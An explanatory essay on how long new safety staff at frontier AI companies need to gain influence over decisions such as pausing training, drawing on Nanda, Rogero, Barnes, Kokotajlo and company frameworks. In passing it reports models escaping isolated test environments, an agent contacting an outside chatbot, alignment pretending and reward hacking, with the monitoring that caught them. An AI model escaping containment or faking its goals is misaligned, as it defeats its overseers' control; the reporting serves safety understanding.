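# How Long New Safety Staff Need to Gain Influence in AI Companies, and Whether There Is Time

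## How major decisions are made in an AI company, and where a new hire starts

Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and a few other firms train the most capable general AI models. These AI companies, which many writers call labs, employ safety staff, whose main job is to reduce severe risks from the company's own AI, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon or escaping human control. *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023), by the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, lists the usual kinds of safety job. Some safety staff do technical research on getting models to behave as people intend. Others study governance, write the company's rules for releasing models, or protect the models from theft.

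Someone with an offer from one of these teams often hopes to influence the company's major decisions, such as whether to release a risky model or stop a training run that looks dangerous. 80,000 Hours advises treating that kind of influence as a bonus rather than a big reason to take the job. In most careers it takes years to gain, and the applicant may not have that long. People with "short timelines" believe that transformative AI, which would change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did, will arrive within a few years. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, the safety researcher Paul Christiano (2026) cites an OpenAI prediction that the company might be able to fully automate AI research within 18 months, though his own guess runs from several months to several years. The applicant would also be joining after others with the same worries have worked at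 the company for years. How long does such a person need to gain influence, and is there that much time left?

### Three levels of decision

A new hire can most easily influence the safety team's own agenda. Neel Nanda, who leads a team at Google DeepMind that studies what goes on inside AI models, described a good deal of freedom at this level in a September 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours. If safety researchers expect a problem to become serious in six or twelve months, they can start preparing for it now, whether or not the rest of the company sees the urgency.

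Getting a safety measure into a product is much harder. According to Nanda, the people who run a commercial model want to know whether the measure works on a problem they care about, how it affects the model's performance, what it costs to run and how hard it is to build in. A monitor meant to catch users planning cybercrime must rarely flag ordinary traffic, and academic researchers often fail to check this. The difficulty of building a measure in also surprises people. A small change to a model's internal calculations may need almost no extra computing power, but it alters code that many other teams depend on, and each team has to work out whether the change breaks anything. A classifier that only reads the model's finished text affects fewer people and meets less resistance.

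Major decisions, such as whether to release a model, pause training or change a safety policy, bind the whole company. OpenAI made several in the summer of 2026, after an unreleased model broke out of its isolated test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported on August 18 that OpenAI had paused frontier training efforts and moved resources towards safety. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company had paused some training for about two weeks and put its largest run on hold. OpenAI was also rewriting its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the policy it uses to judge whether a model is too dangerous to release. In *Path to Astra*, published on September 1, OpenAI rated a model "Critical" for cyberattack capability for the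 first time and set stronger safeguards for its release. All of this became public within two weeks, which is hardly enough time for a newcomer to build a reputation, so anyone who influenced these decisions was probably well placed beforehand.

Whether something is a product measure or a major decision depends partly on the resources it requires. After the breach, OpenAI made a new kind of monitoring mandatory for its most capable training runs. A research team might propose a technical safety measure like this, but Constantin estimates that it takes roughly 20% more computing power, so the choice affects everyone who needs computing power.

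### How a decision travels

Nanda thinks outsiders often make wrong predictions about organisations of more than about a thousand people because they picture each one as a single mind pursuing one goal. Nobody at the top can follow everything, so leaders delegate. Some people hold authority over particular matters, and others are responsible for defending particular things the organisation needs. All of them are busy, so they rely on advisers or on deputies who decide for them. Many questions are settled at that level, fairly far down the hierarchy. Questions that are important, or that people disagree about strongly enough, go to increasingly senior people until they reach someone who can simply decide.

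This arrangement gives advisers a lot of room to influence decisions. An executive with little time for a hard technical question will tend to rely on someone they already listen to, whatever that person's title, and Nanda thinks safety researchers can aim to become that person. But escalation also works against new hires. Pausing a training run costs money and delays work, so people will disagree about it and pass the decision up to senior staff. New hires are therefore likely to have the least say in the decisions that drew them to the job.

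Many useful changes are uncontested, but some of these still take a very long time, or never happen, unless a safety team makes them happen. Nanda once assumed that if a change was worth making, somebody inside the company would already be making it. He came to think this was badly wrong, because companies generally employ nobody whose whole job is to look for missed improvements across the organisation, least of all in safety.

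Nanda is one team leader, and he was describing how large organisations delegate in general, not Google DeepMind in particular. But OpenAI's published procedures are much like what he describes.

### A formal review at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 18, 2026) describes three stages in the life of a model: research, internal deployment (when staff use it in their work) and external deployment (when the public gets it). A model moves to the next stage only after a safety review of both the model and the safeguards around it (日本時事新聞, *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内*, 2026).

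During research, OpenAI trains the model without an internet connection and monitors what it does. Letting staff use the model is much riskier, because it can then reach the internet, the company's internal messages and its source code. Before giving staff access, the company tests whether the model tries to get around restrictions and whether monitors would detect this. It does more testing for public release, and outside organisations also test the most capable models.

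OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has the fullest public account of who decides. Before a release, staff test the model and report the results to the Safety Advisory Group, which is made up of leaders from different parts of the company. The group judges whether the model has crossed a threshold of dangerous capability. If it has, a second report covers the planned safeguards and the remaining risk. The group can then recommend release, ask for more evidence, or recommend stronger safeguards or different conditions.

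OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group can only make recommendations. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision and can do so without the group's participation. OpenAI says the group cannot "filibuster". The board's Safety and Security Committee can review decisions, and the board can reverse them.

Only some of the people involved are publicly known. OpenAI's leadership appoints the advisory group's members for one-year terms and picks its chair, but the framework names none of them. A Chinese news item, 凤凰网's *OpenAI宣布知名AI末日论者加入董事会 安全审查持续收紧* (2026), names Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, as head of the board committee and reports that Christiano was joining it in September 2026. It also says the committee has the final say over new releases, but under the 2025 rules this is true only in that the board can overturn the chief executive's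 decisions.

Some of these rules may not last, given the rewrite OpenAI announced in August, but the basic structure has been fairly stable so far. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, still refers readers to the 2025 decision rules, and in the November account the advisory group may check the decision at each stage while the board committee oversees. Review seems to be moving earlier. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September, argues that the company should require structured safety documents before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), long before the question of release comes up.

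Other companies have similar policies. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, finds that they share commitments to halt development under certain conditions and to set up internal and external oversight, though each is different. Nanda values such policies because they force a company to make a decision at a point it chose in advance. He says that when Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro set off an early warning for cyberattack capability, people were suddenly motivated to build protections.

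### Where a new hire starts

A new researcher has no vote in these decisions, but they help research and write the reports that the advisory group largely relies on to judge a model. At OpenAI, they also have some rights as an employee from their first week. Anyone can report a suspected breach of the Preparedness Framework, and anyone can ask for a summary of a model's test results and of the advisory group's recommendation, with limits for very sensitive material. According to 日本時事新聞, any employee can also propose an incident for public disclosure, and the advisory group decides whether to publish it if people disagree.

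Changing the rules is harder. The Frontier Governance Framework lists who may propose updates to it: the advisory group, the heads of safety systems and of preparedness, the chief information security officer, the chief compliance officer, the general counsel and executive leadership. A new hire with a good idea for the policy has to persuade one of them to propose it.

When Nanda gave his interview, a new member of his team at Google DeepMind reported to him, and he reported to Rohin Shah, one of a few senior people who connect the safety staff with the rest of the organisation. For someone starting at the bottom of that reporting line, the immediate manager's trust matters first, and the chief executive's matters much later, if at all.

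Major decisions sometimes start with something noticed at a low level of the company. On September 20, 2026, an AI agent in training at OpenAI found a gap in its isolation and sent questions to an outside chatbot. According to 日本時事新聞, the monitoring system caught this within 15 minutes, a person began investigating three minutes later, and the company stopped the job about two and a half hours after that. OpenAI then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1. Whoever read the first alert had some part in that decision, although people well above them presumably made the judgement about an eleven-day halt.

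### What decision-making trust consists of

Most safety staff advise the executives who make decisions, so their influence depends on decision-making trust, meaning the executives' willingness to ask for their judgement and to act on it. Both are necessary, since an executive can consult a safety researcher every week without changing any decisions.

Competence is the obvious part of gaining influence, and the easiest to bring from another job. Nanda calls a published paper a credential that a researcher can carry anywhere, so a new hire may arrive with some of that competence already established.

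Being accurate about risk is different from being competent. If a brilliant researcher calls every new model dangerous, their warnings don't help a decision maker tell which ones are. Nanda cares a good deal that DeepMind's safety team says when a worry is scaremongering, because he thinks people otherwise won't listen when something is really wrong. Accuracy takes longer to show than competence, because colleagues need to see a few of a person's warnings, and a few of their reassurances, turn out right.

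Discretion means that a leader can share an unfinished plan or a security problem without worrying where it will end up. The rules on this can be hard to interpret, even for experienced people. In October 2026, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety employees whom OpenAI had just dismissed, addressed *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* to the board committee and the advisory group, writing about how staff may work with outside experts. They say they had followed the working norms of the time, deny being the source of a press leak, and warn that their former colleagues can no longer tell what is allowed. This is one side of a dispute, but whether the three misjudged the norms or the company changed them, a newcomer would find them even harder to judge.

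Finally, reliability means doing what you said you would do. Nanda observes that it is much easier to get a busy engineering team to accept code that already works than to get it to spend time on something a researcher promises is a good idea. People who have delivered before presumably find it easier to ask for that time.

All of this is distinct from seniority (rank and authority in the company) and tenure (time spent there). The three tend to rise together, but not always. Nanda became a team leader within months of joining DeepMind because the previous leader stepped down, so he had rank with very little tenure. A member of OpenAI's advisory group has rank by definition, but the chief executive can still reject the group's advice.

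Trust is also personal, so a researcher can lose influence when the person who trusted them leaves. In July, Stan (2026) reported in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* that Johannes Heidecke was leaving OpenAI as the company merged safety with research under a new vice president. A researcher who had spent two years earning Heidecke's trust would have had to start again with someone else.

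People hold roughly three views about late entrants. Some think it is too late for them to gain influence, because leaders already have safety advisers they rely on and a newcomer will not become one of them before transformative AI arrives. Others think a capable person can earn trust in months rather than years. Still others think the question matters less than applicants suppose, because a new hire can reduce risk through their own work without ever swaying a major decision.

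## The view that it is too late and influence belongs to those already senior

Joe Rogero works on communications at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants governments to halt the development of superhuman AI. In June 2025 he explained why he always says no when software engineers ask him whether to take a job at an AI company. He had trouble constructing a strong version of one argument for joining, that an insider could steer the company's decisions. He thinks it is plainly true that nobody entering the field now will be in a position to slow the development of superhuman AI from inside a company.

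Rogero first argues that competition lets the most reckless company set the pace, and the others have to keep up or lose their investors. He thinks this is true even of Anthropic, which he credits with trying. If its alignment researchers (who work on getting AI to pursue the goals people intend) advised against training the next model, he doubts the company could follow that advice for long.

Many of the safety-minded employees who might have done the advising had already left OpenAI, and Rogero thinks those who remain have limited professional capital. They can object to some things, but each objection uses up goodwill they need to keep their positions. Psychologists describe something similar in small groups, which they call idiosyncrasy credit. A new hire presumably has the least goodwill to draw on.

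Seniority also affects what insiders know. Companies worry about leaks, so Rogero, writing about whistleblowing, expects them to reserve key information for senior researchers and to restrict access further as the stakes rise. Some current employees say privately that they would go public if they saw an imminent danger, and a late entrant is unlikely to see more than they do. Restricted access also makes persuasion harder, because it is difficult to argue against releasing a model without knowing how it did in testing. OpenAI lets any employee ask for a summary of test results, which helps a bit, but the exception for very sensitive material may cover the results that matter most.

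Rogero says that to steer a company, an insider would have to gain a position of influence in an organisation already committed to moving fast, avoid adopting its way of thinking, push the whole organisation against its financial incentives, and survive the backlash long enough to make a difference. He thinks people have already tried this and failed because the incentives were too strong.

### Multiplying the four conditions

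Rogero doesn't put numbers on these conditions, but much of the argument's force comes from a newcomer having to meet all four. If, for illustration, a capable newcomer had an independent 50% chance of meeting each one, the chance of meeting all four would be 0.5⁴, or about 6%.

The conditions probably aren't independent, though, so the chance of meeting each later one should assume that the person has met the earlier ones. Someone who rose to an influential position while openly worried about catastrophe has shown that they can hold on to an unpopular view and that their bosses will tolerate it. So perhaps the chances are 50%, 70%, 80% and 90%, which multiply to about 25%, four times the first answer.

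Dependence can also lower the overall chance. If a company mostly promotes people who have come to share its outlook, the people who gain influence are the ones most likely to have been captured. If the chance of avoiding capture falls to 20% and the other three chances stay at 50%, the overall chance is 2.5%. Which case is more realistic depends on how a company treats people who disagree with it, and outsiders have little evidence on this.

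Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the institute where Rogero works, has criticised this general style of reasoning. He argues in Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* that a forecaster who divides an event into stages, and is too cautious to call any stage very likely, can make almost anything look impossible. Ten stages at 80% each, for example, give an overall probability of about 11%. The first error on his list, quoted in the blog post *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016), is multiplying absolute probabilities where conditional ones are needed.

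The four conditions also describe only one route to influence. A junior researcher might instead convince a senior colleague who has already met all four. The 6% figure is the chance for one person. If 20 people each had an independent 6% chance, there would be roughly a 70% chance that at least one succeeded. In practice they would face the same incentives, often in the same company, so they would tend to fail together.

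### Changing a team and changing a company

Bilal Chughtai makes a milder claim in *Reasons for and against working on technical AI safety* (January 2025), which he wrote shortly before joining an AI company's safety team. He thinks a new hire may be able to shift their own team's views on safety, but that shifting the whole organisation's views is substantially harder, and probably far harder than applicants expect. His main example is the safety-focused employees who left OpenAI in 2024 after losing confidence in its leadership. Some of them were extremely senior, which suggests that seniority isn't enough to change an organisation's views either.

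Chughtai does think employees have some power. He credits their support with Sam Altman's return as OpenAI's chief executive after the board removed him in 2023. But in that case much of the staff acted together in support of the chief executive, so it is weak evidence about what one new safety researcher could do against a chief executive's wishes.

Chughtai also discusses capture. People's views tend to drift towards those of the people they read and talk to every day, and the typical employee of an AI company may be less frightened of future models than a new hire is. The drift can be too slow for the new hire to notice. Employees also receive company shares over several years, which gives them a financial stake in the company's success and may keep them there longer than they would otherwise stay. Chughtai allows that a new hire's views might instead move closer to the truth, if people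 inside the company understand the situation better. This makes capture hard to diagnose, because people will report worrying less whether they have learned something or been worn down.

Beth Barnes, who worked at OpenAI before founding METR, doubts that most technical researchers are suited to internal persuasion. In a June 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, she said the track record of people who joined AI companies to shift their colleagues' beliefs looks pretty bad. She said many gave up and left, and only a small minority did relatively well. She thinks joining for this reason makes sense for people whose comparative advantage is institutional politics and who plan to spend most of their working time on it. But she often hears the plan from introverted technical researchers who in practice code for eight hours a day.

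Her point is partly about skill and partly about time. It takes many hours to learn who decides what, find out what those people worry about and get a proposal in front of them. A researcher whose manager expects experimental results will struggle to find that time.

Barnes also thinks AI companies select moderately against people with very strong principles. She finds this sensible in many ways, because such people are often unreasonable to work with. But it gives some support to the pessimistic calculation, since the selection begins before anyone is promoted.

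Another problem with trying to change colleagues' beliefs is that many of them already believe in the danger. When Barnes was at OpenAI, a lot of people would, if she asked the right series of questions, put something like a 10% or 20% chance on their own work leading to everyone's death, but they didn't connect this with what they did. People now say such things in public. According to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%. He added that the company has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) and isn't clearly on track to find one. A newcomer who brings these colleagues one more argument that AI is dangerous probably won't change much. Proposing something specific the company could do differently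 seems more promising, but that requires inside knowledge that new hires lack.

Barnes's judgement carries some weight because she has seen these companies both as an employee and as an outside evaluator. But it is an impression rather than a count, and people who resign in frustration are much easier to notice than people who quietly persuade a manager. She also runs an organisation that competes with AI companies for researchers.

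### A smaller circle for the last decisions

The argument so far assumes that decisions will keep being made roughly as they are now. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, expects fewer people to be involved just as the decisions become most important. He predicted this in April 2025 in AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*. He defines AGI as a system at least as good as the best humans at every cognitive task, which is a higher bar than transformative AI.

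Kokotajlo thinks a company that builds AGI will by default keep it secret for some months, because its leaders will fear a public backlash, rivals who race harder, and opponents who might shut them down. He expects that only company leaders, security staff and a few teams in an internal silo will know what the latest systems can do. A few dozen people will assess whether those systems are trustworthy. A similarly small group of executives and some US executive branch officials will read their reports and decide which concerns to take seriously.

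Kokotajlo gives examples of questions that might reach that group. One is what to do if the system has behaved well so far but someone suspects that it is only pretending to have the goals its developers wanted. Another is whether to retrain the system so that people can follow its thinking, when retraining would take a lot of time and money, produce a weaker system, and might not work. He expects the arguments over such questions to involve a lot of speculation and few calculations, which leaves a great deal to the judgement of whoever is in the group.

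The circle could also shrink without any secrecy. Once AI does most of the research, people become a slow and expensive part of it, so a company under competitive pressure has an ordinary business reason to involve fewer of them. Senior research directors and executives would probably keep their roles longest. One commenter on Buck Shlegeris's *Ten people on the inside* (2025) imagines the extreme case, a secret project run by a small trusted group while the rest of the company carries on with its work. Another, drawing on experience at Google, replies that information already spreads poorly in any fast-moving organisation of more than a thousand people, whether or not anybody is hiding it.

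The evidence from 2026 is mixed. In September, OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern", and two days later that an unreleased model, stronger than its newest product, had solved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics. OpenAI was therefore much more open about capabilities than Kokotajlo's scenario would suggest, although his threshold is higher than anything it has announced. But a company can publicise its models' capabilities and still let very few people decide how to respond to them.

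If Kokotajlo is right, a newcomer's deadline comes earlier than transformative AI, because they need to be inside the silo before it closes. They still have a chance, because he expects the few dozen people checking the system to come from teams like the one that tests OpenAI's models for dangerous capabilities, and a new hire can join such a team directly. They could then help write the reports, but they would have little say in what the executives do after reading them.

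### Slowing the company and affecting a decision

Slowing the development of superhuman AI is among the hardest things to ask of an insider, and even very senior people doubt they can do it alone. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in September 2026 that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to responsibly keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer. Yet Axios found that AI leaders were asking governments, rivals and outside institutions to impose restraint on the whole field. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, answered that America can't pause because China won't.

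This supports Rogero's conclusion but weakens the idea that the problem is joining too late. If competition stops a chief scientist from slowing down, it would also stop someone who had joined in 2018 and risen to the top. Companies do sometimes slow down a little, but OpenAI's two short pauses in 2026 both followed containment failures. Those incidents seem to have led to pauses that years of internal argument had not, though people who had argued for caution earlier may have made it easier for leaders to react.

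Many major decisions don't involve slowing the company much. A company can attach conditions to a release, demand more evidence before giving staff a new model, or require monitoring during training. OpenAI's mandatory monitoring, for example, made its training more expensive without stopping it. Someone could contribute to a decision like that without pushing an entire organisation against its incentives. Rogero's points about access and professional capital are still good reasons to expect a newcomer to have little say, but they don't show that a newcomer will have none.

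Even if late entrants can't affect any major decision, whether they should join still depends on what else the job achieves, what harm it does and what they would do otherwise. Rogero thinks most safety research at AI companies either helps them build stronger models or gives them an excuse to carry on, and he would rather see people work in policy or at independent research groups. These claims support his "no" more than lateness does. If they are right, gaining influence quickly would have to make up for a good deal of harm.

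Earlier in 2025, Rogero also wrote that an argument had moved him somewhat in favour of having at least a few competent, safety-conscious people at the major companies, so that the safety movement keeps some access to what is going on as secrecy grows. He still thought that one more researcher at Anthropic was probably not worthwhile. By that reasoning, the answer should depend on how many such people a company already has, rather than always being no.

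### The case for a very small improvement

A common reply to this view is that the odds of success hardly matter when so much is at stake. Suppose there is a 20% chance that AI companies will manage to align superintelligence, and that one determined person could raise it to 20.01%. If failure would kill all of the roughly eight billion people alive today, that increase would save about 800,000 lives in expectation, which very few careers can match.

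The arithmetic is correct, but the 0.01 is an assumption. Even if the chance of success is 20%, one employee may not be able to change it, because it might depend almost entirely on how hard the technical problem is. If a thousand safety staff together raised the odds by ten percentage points, they would average 0.01 points each, and the next person to join would probably add less than that. Someone relying only on influence over major decisions, with the 6% chance of gaining it given earlier, would have to add 0.16 points if they succeeded in order to average 0.01.

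The improvement also depends on who would otherwise get the job. Chughtai points out that far more people want to work on these teams than the companies can hire, and the next-best candidate may or may not be much worse.

A newcomer's work could also do net harm if it speeds up AI and leaves independent researchers less time. Suppose independent researchers, given enough time, would have an 80% chance of solving alignment, and the companies a 20% chance. Assume the two chances are independent and that either success would be enough. The newcomer's help to the companies then matters only in the 20% of cases where the independent researchers fail, while the independent researchers' lost time matters in the 80% of cases where the companies fail. Raising the companies' chance by 0.01 points therefore does net harm if it lowers the independent researchers' chance by more than 0.0025 points. If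 the two starting chances were swapped, the work would do net harm only if it lowered the independent researchers' chance by more than 0.04 points.

Nobody can measure effects this small, so even whether the total is positive or negative is a judgement based on who is more likely to solve the problem and how much safety work speeds up AI. Rogero and the people who make this reply disagree on both questions. The enormous stakes don't resolve the disagreement, because they also raise the value of any other job that might shift the odds by a hundredth of a point.

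## The view that trust can be earned quickly

The first of Rogero's four conditions, gaining a position of influence, may be easier to meet than it sounds. Executives at a company that changes direction every few months need good technical advice quickly, and they may care more about whether someone's recent judgements were right than about when that person joined. If so, decision makers could be asking a capable newcomer for their opinion within months, or at most a year or two. Neel Nanda comes closest to making this case in an interview, but he was explaining how safety staff can have an effect at all, and he gave no timetable.

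### Work nobody else is doing

Nanda used to assume that somebody would already be making any worthwhile change. He told 80,000 Hours that this resembles his reason for rarely trading shares, which is that someone else would already have made any profitable trade. He now thinks the assumption fails even for markets. Hedge funds sometimes make a lot of money because their specialists notice what others miss, and a safety team can likewise notice dangers that product teams aren't looking for.

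Some of this work stays undone because many machine learning researchers prefer to fix problems they can already see, given how hard future ones are to predict. Nanda considers that reasonable in many contexts, but some safety problems are subtle and take a long time to fix. If a company waits until such a problem is urgent, it will probably use the standard remedy of adding training data that targets the bad behaviour. He expects that to fail for something like deception.

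A newcomer can also find undone work inside the safety team. At Google DeepMind, the team set up a small engineering group, run by Vikrant Varma, to speed up everyone else's research. The team was small and its work was unusual, so it had many needs that nobody had met, even at a mature technology company. Nanda thinks the group has had a very large effect, and that a good engineer could help it without knowing any machine learning.

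Nanda doesn't claim that useful work leads to trust, but the inference seems natural, because finishing a job that others left undone is evidence of competence and reliability. How fast trust develops depends on what colleagues are judging. He estimates that researchers find out within minutes or hours whether their code works, within days or weeks whether they designed an experiment well, and only after some months whether a project was worth doing. A manager might therefore trust a newcomer's coding after a month, but need a year to see them choose three good four-month projects. Influence over decisions depends mostly on trust in someone's judgment about what is worth doing, since that is what executives want to know.

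It helps to choose work that other teams already want. One of Nanda's examples is a monitor that reads a model's written reasoning to catch reward hacking, where the model scores well without doing the task properly. Reward hacking makes models less useful to customers, so product teams have their own reasons to support the monitor. Once it is running, it is much easier to persuade people to add a check for more dangerous behaviour, and the person who built it has allies outside the safety team. But some work is undone because few people value it, and a newcomer who does it may not impress anyone with the power to make decisions.

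### Starting things at OpenAI

Calvin French-Owen, an engineer who worked at OpenAI from May 2024 to June 2025, described a company where this approach should work well. In a July 2025 essay, quoted at length in Gizmodo's *A Top Engineer Reveals OpenAI’s Culture of Secrets and Chaos*, he wrote that when he asked about the roadmap for the next quarter, he was told there wasn't one. A few people would start something "without asking permission", and a team formed around it if it showed promise. *Here’s What It’s Like to Work at OpenAI* (Shibu, 2025) reports that he also thought the company promoted people for having the best ideas, and cared little about how well they presented at meetings or played politics. His own team of 17 built and launched the coding assistant Codex in seven weeks.

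Changes to the models themselves could start small too. *Reflections on OpenAI* (Willison, 2025) highlights a passage in which French-Owen says that most ideas begin as small experiments, and that researchers build the promising ones into a bigger training run. A new researcher with a good result might therefore change how OpenAI trains a model without having any rank.

French-Owen wasn't a typical newcomer, though. He had co-founded Segment, a data company that Twilio bought for $3.2 billion, so his colleagues had reason to take him seriously from the first day. Codex was also a commercial product, with competitors such as Anthropic's Claude Code. Even so, three or four rival prototypes were circulating before the company decided to push for a launch, so some of the people who had started one without permission presumably saw another version go ahead instead.

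More importantly, safety staff often want to delay or stop something, and nobody can do that without permission. French-Owen also saw more attention to practical risks, such as hate speech, self-harm and help with biological weapons, than to theoretical ones, such as AI systems seeking power. Someone worried about theoretical risks would probably find fewer colleagues eager to join their project. Acting first may also have become riskier since he left. The three safety employees whom OpenAI dismissed in 2026 say they had followed the working norms of the time.

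### Becoming a trusted technical adviser

Nanda sees a lot of potential in becoming a neutral technical adviser, someone who really understands safety but isn't ideological about it. He says this requires working out who the key decision makers are, building a reputation with them for being thoughtful, and spending a lot of time away from research, though it needn't involve playing politics. As an example, he credits his manager, Rohin Shah, with helping Google DeepMind go in safer directions, largely in this way.

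An adviser of this kind has to give answers that depend on the evidence. Nanda considers "just do the safer thing" far too simple as advice, because a complicated system can be safer in many ways and somebody has to say which ones matter. Executives also have little reason to consult an adviser whose recommendation they can predict, which is partly why Nanda wants safety staff to say when a risk is exaggerated.

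A dozen judgements, if most are right, may be enough to earn this sort of trust. Suppose an executive thinks a new adviser is equally likely to be a good judge of risk, who is right 80% of the time, or a poor one, who is right half the time. If the adviser gets three of their first four judgements right, the executive should put the chance that the adviser is a good judge at about 62%. After ten right out of twelve, the chance is about 95%.

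Testing a dozen predictions could take three months or several years, depending on how soon the outcomes are known. The company will find out within weeks whether a monitor flags too much ordinary traffic, or whether a new model passes a particular capability test. Warnings about catastrophe are much harder to check. If the company listens and adds safeguards, nobody may ever learn whether the danger was real. A newcomer who wants a track record quickly should therefore make many small predictions, although being right about monitors is only modest evidence of being right about whether to pause training.

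Reassurances are harder to score than they seem. The company can release the model and see whether the harm appears, but if a release has a 5% chance of causing serious harm, an adviser who calls it safe will look right 19 times out of 20. Executives also like hearing that they can go ahead, so an adviser can become popular by being agreeable and mistake that popularity for a reputation for accuracy. The adviser can't really tell the difference until they recommend something expensive.

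### Arriving with a reputation

Some people earn much of this trust before they are hired. Nanda says published papers are a credential researchers can carry anywhere, but a paper helps only if people at the company take the time to see that it is good. They are more likely to take that time if the author has a prestigious doctorate or is someone they know. Josh Engels's interpretability research had already convinced Nanda, so Nanda persuaded Engels, a member of his team, to drop out of a PhD a few years early.

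Mentoring can have the same effect. By September 2025 Nanda had mentored about 50 people, many of them through MATS, a programme that pairs newcomers to AI safety with experienced researchers. About seven of the 50 were doing important work at AI companies. One MATS graduate, Arthur Conmy, was running the Google DeepMind team that tries to turn interpretability research into tools for the company's products. Nanda had watched people like Conmy work before they became colleagues, so he already had some basis for judging them.

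The most eminent researchers can move straight into a rival company. In June 2026, Google lost two of them within a day of each other (Fortune, 2026). Noam Shazeer, who co-led its Gemini models, went to OpenAI, and John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for the protein-structure system AlphaFold, went to Anthropic. Neither is likely to wait years for executives to listen to him. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who was well known for his writing on AI risk before he joined Anthropic, is more like the people who apply for safety jobs.

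All of this makes trust look quicker to earn than it is, because people can start earning it before they are hired. Nanda led a team within months of joining Google DeepMind, but he had already worked on interpretability at Anthropic. For an applicant with no reputation, two years spent building one elsewhere use up as much of the remaining time as two years spent inside the company. Executives also can't learn from a paper whether its author keeps confidences or delivers on time, so even a well-known researcher has to earn some of their trust after arriving.

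### How quickly a newcomer stops being new

In a company that is growing very fast, a newcomer will soon have been there longer than most of their colleagues. Suppose the company has N employees when the newcomer joins, headcount multiplies by G every year, and nobody leaves. After t years the company has N × Gᵗ employees, and N of them have been there longer than the newcomer, which is a share of G⁻ᵗ.

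French-Owen's account fits this well. He wrote that OpenAI had a little over 1,000 people when he joined and over 3,000 a year later, by which time he was in the top 30% by tenure. With G at 3 and t at 1, the formula gives 33%. Departures can explain the difference. If a tenth of the original 1,000 had left, the remaining 900 would be 30% of 3,000.

Growth since then has differed a lot between companies. Anthropic grew from roughly 940 employees at the end of 2024 to about 5,300 on September 30, 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026). That is an increase of about 2.7 times a year. OpenAI's growth slowed. Palazzolo (2026), in *OpenAI*, an organisation chart for the news site The Information, put its staff at roughly 4,500 in July 2026, about one and a half times the figure French-Owen gave a year earlier.

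| Company and period | Growth per year (G) | Staff with longer tenure after 1 year | After 2 years at that rate | Time to reach the top 10% by tenure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, mid-2024 to mid-2025 | 3.0 | 33% | 11% | 2.1 years |
| Anthropic, end of 2024 to September 2026 | 2.7 | 37% | 14% | 2.3 years |
| OpenAI, mid-2025 to mid-2026 | 1.5 | 67% | 44% | 5.7 years |

OpenAI's growth may have sped up again. Tetley (2026), citing the Financial Times, reported in March that the company planned to grow from about 4,500 people to about 8,000 by the end of the year. If it did, about 56% of the staff in December would have joined before someone who started in March. But in July it apparently still had most of that hiring to do.

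Becoming one of a company's longer-serving employees probably helps. People who have been there longer know why a rule exists and whom to ask about it, so newer colleagues come to them. But late entrants benefit only from growth after they join. Someone who joined Anthropic at the end of 2024 had about 940 people ahead of them, while someone who joined in September 2026 had about 5,300. For the later hire to reach the top 37% by tenure within a year, Anthropic would have to grow to more than 14,000 people, and the same 5,300 would still be ahead, apart from any who left. Companies may not keep hiring that fast, particularly if AI takes over more of junior staff's work.

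The formula also covers the whole company, including sales staff and lawyers. A safety team may grow faster or slower than the company does, and when an executive is choosing whom to ask about a dangerous model, a team member's tenure relative to the rest of the team probably matters more than tenure relative to all employees.

### Few seats at the top

The main objection is that the number of senior positions doesn't increase with headcount. If a company with 30 senior positions grows from 1,000 people to 3,000, the share of staff who can hold one falls from 3% to 1%. During his year at the company, French-Owen rose from the bottom to the top 30% by tenure, but about 900 people still had at least as much tenure as he did, and they would have been competing for perhaps 30 positions.

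The number 30 is roughly right for OpenAI. The November 2025 version of The Information's chart, *OpenAI* (Palazzolo and Muppidi, 2025), listed "more than 30 people with power" at a company of more than 3,000. The July 2026 version has the same phrase for a company of roughly 4,500, which makes 30 seats about 0.7% of the staff. The charts are only loose evidence that the number of seats hasn't grown, because they list whoever the journalists consider powerful and the wording may simply have been left unchanged between updates.

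Even if the number of senior jobs did grow with headcount, getting one through tenure would be slow. At a company that tripled every year and gave the most senior 3% of jobs to its longest-serving people, a newcomer would wait about 3.2 years. If the number of senior jobs were fixed at 30, growth wouldn't help, and the 1,001st employee would have to wait for 971 people to leave. No company promotes strictly by tenure, but anyone who gets a senior job quickly will have done it through talent, reputation or luck, with little help from growth.

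Some positions of power, such as a co-founder's, are not open to new hires. Under the terms in Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), its registration for a stock market listing, the seven co-founders together control 50.1% of the votes on general stockholder matters, and an independent trust elects most of the board. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders will largely run the company indefinitely, and that they and the employees together can overrule the trust. Employees get their own class of shares, with votes on a few matters, so a new hire may have a little formal power.

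An adviser doesn't need one of these seats, so the objection is less damaging to Nanda's route than to ordinary promotion. It still applies to some extent, because executives can listen closely to only so many people. Nanda says that only a few senior people at Google DeepMind deal with the rest of the organisation on safety, and that the vast majority of those who affect safety there do something else. Shah's example shows that the role exists, but a newcomer would compete with Shah and his colleagues for the same executives' attention.

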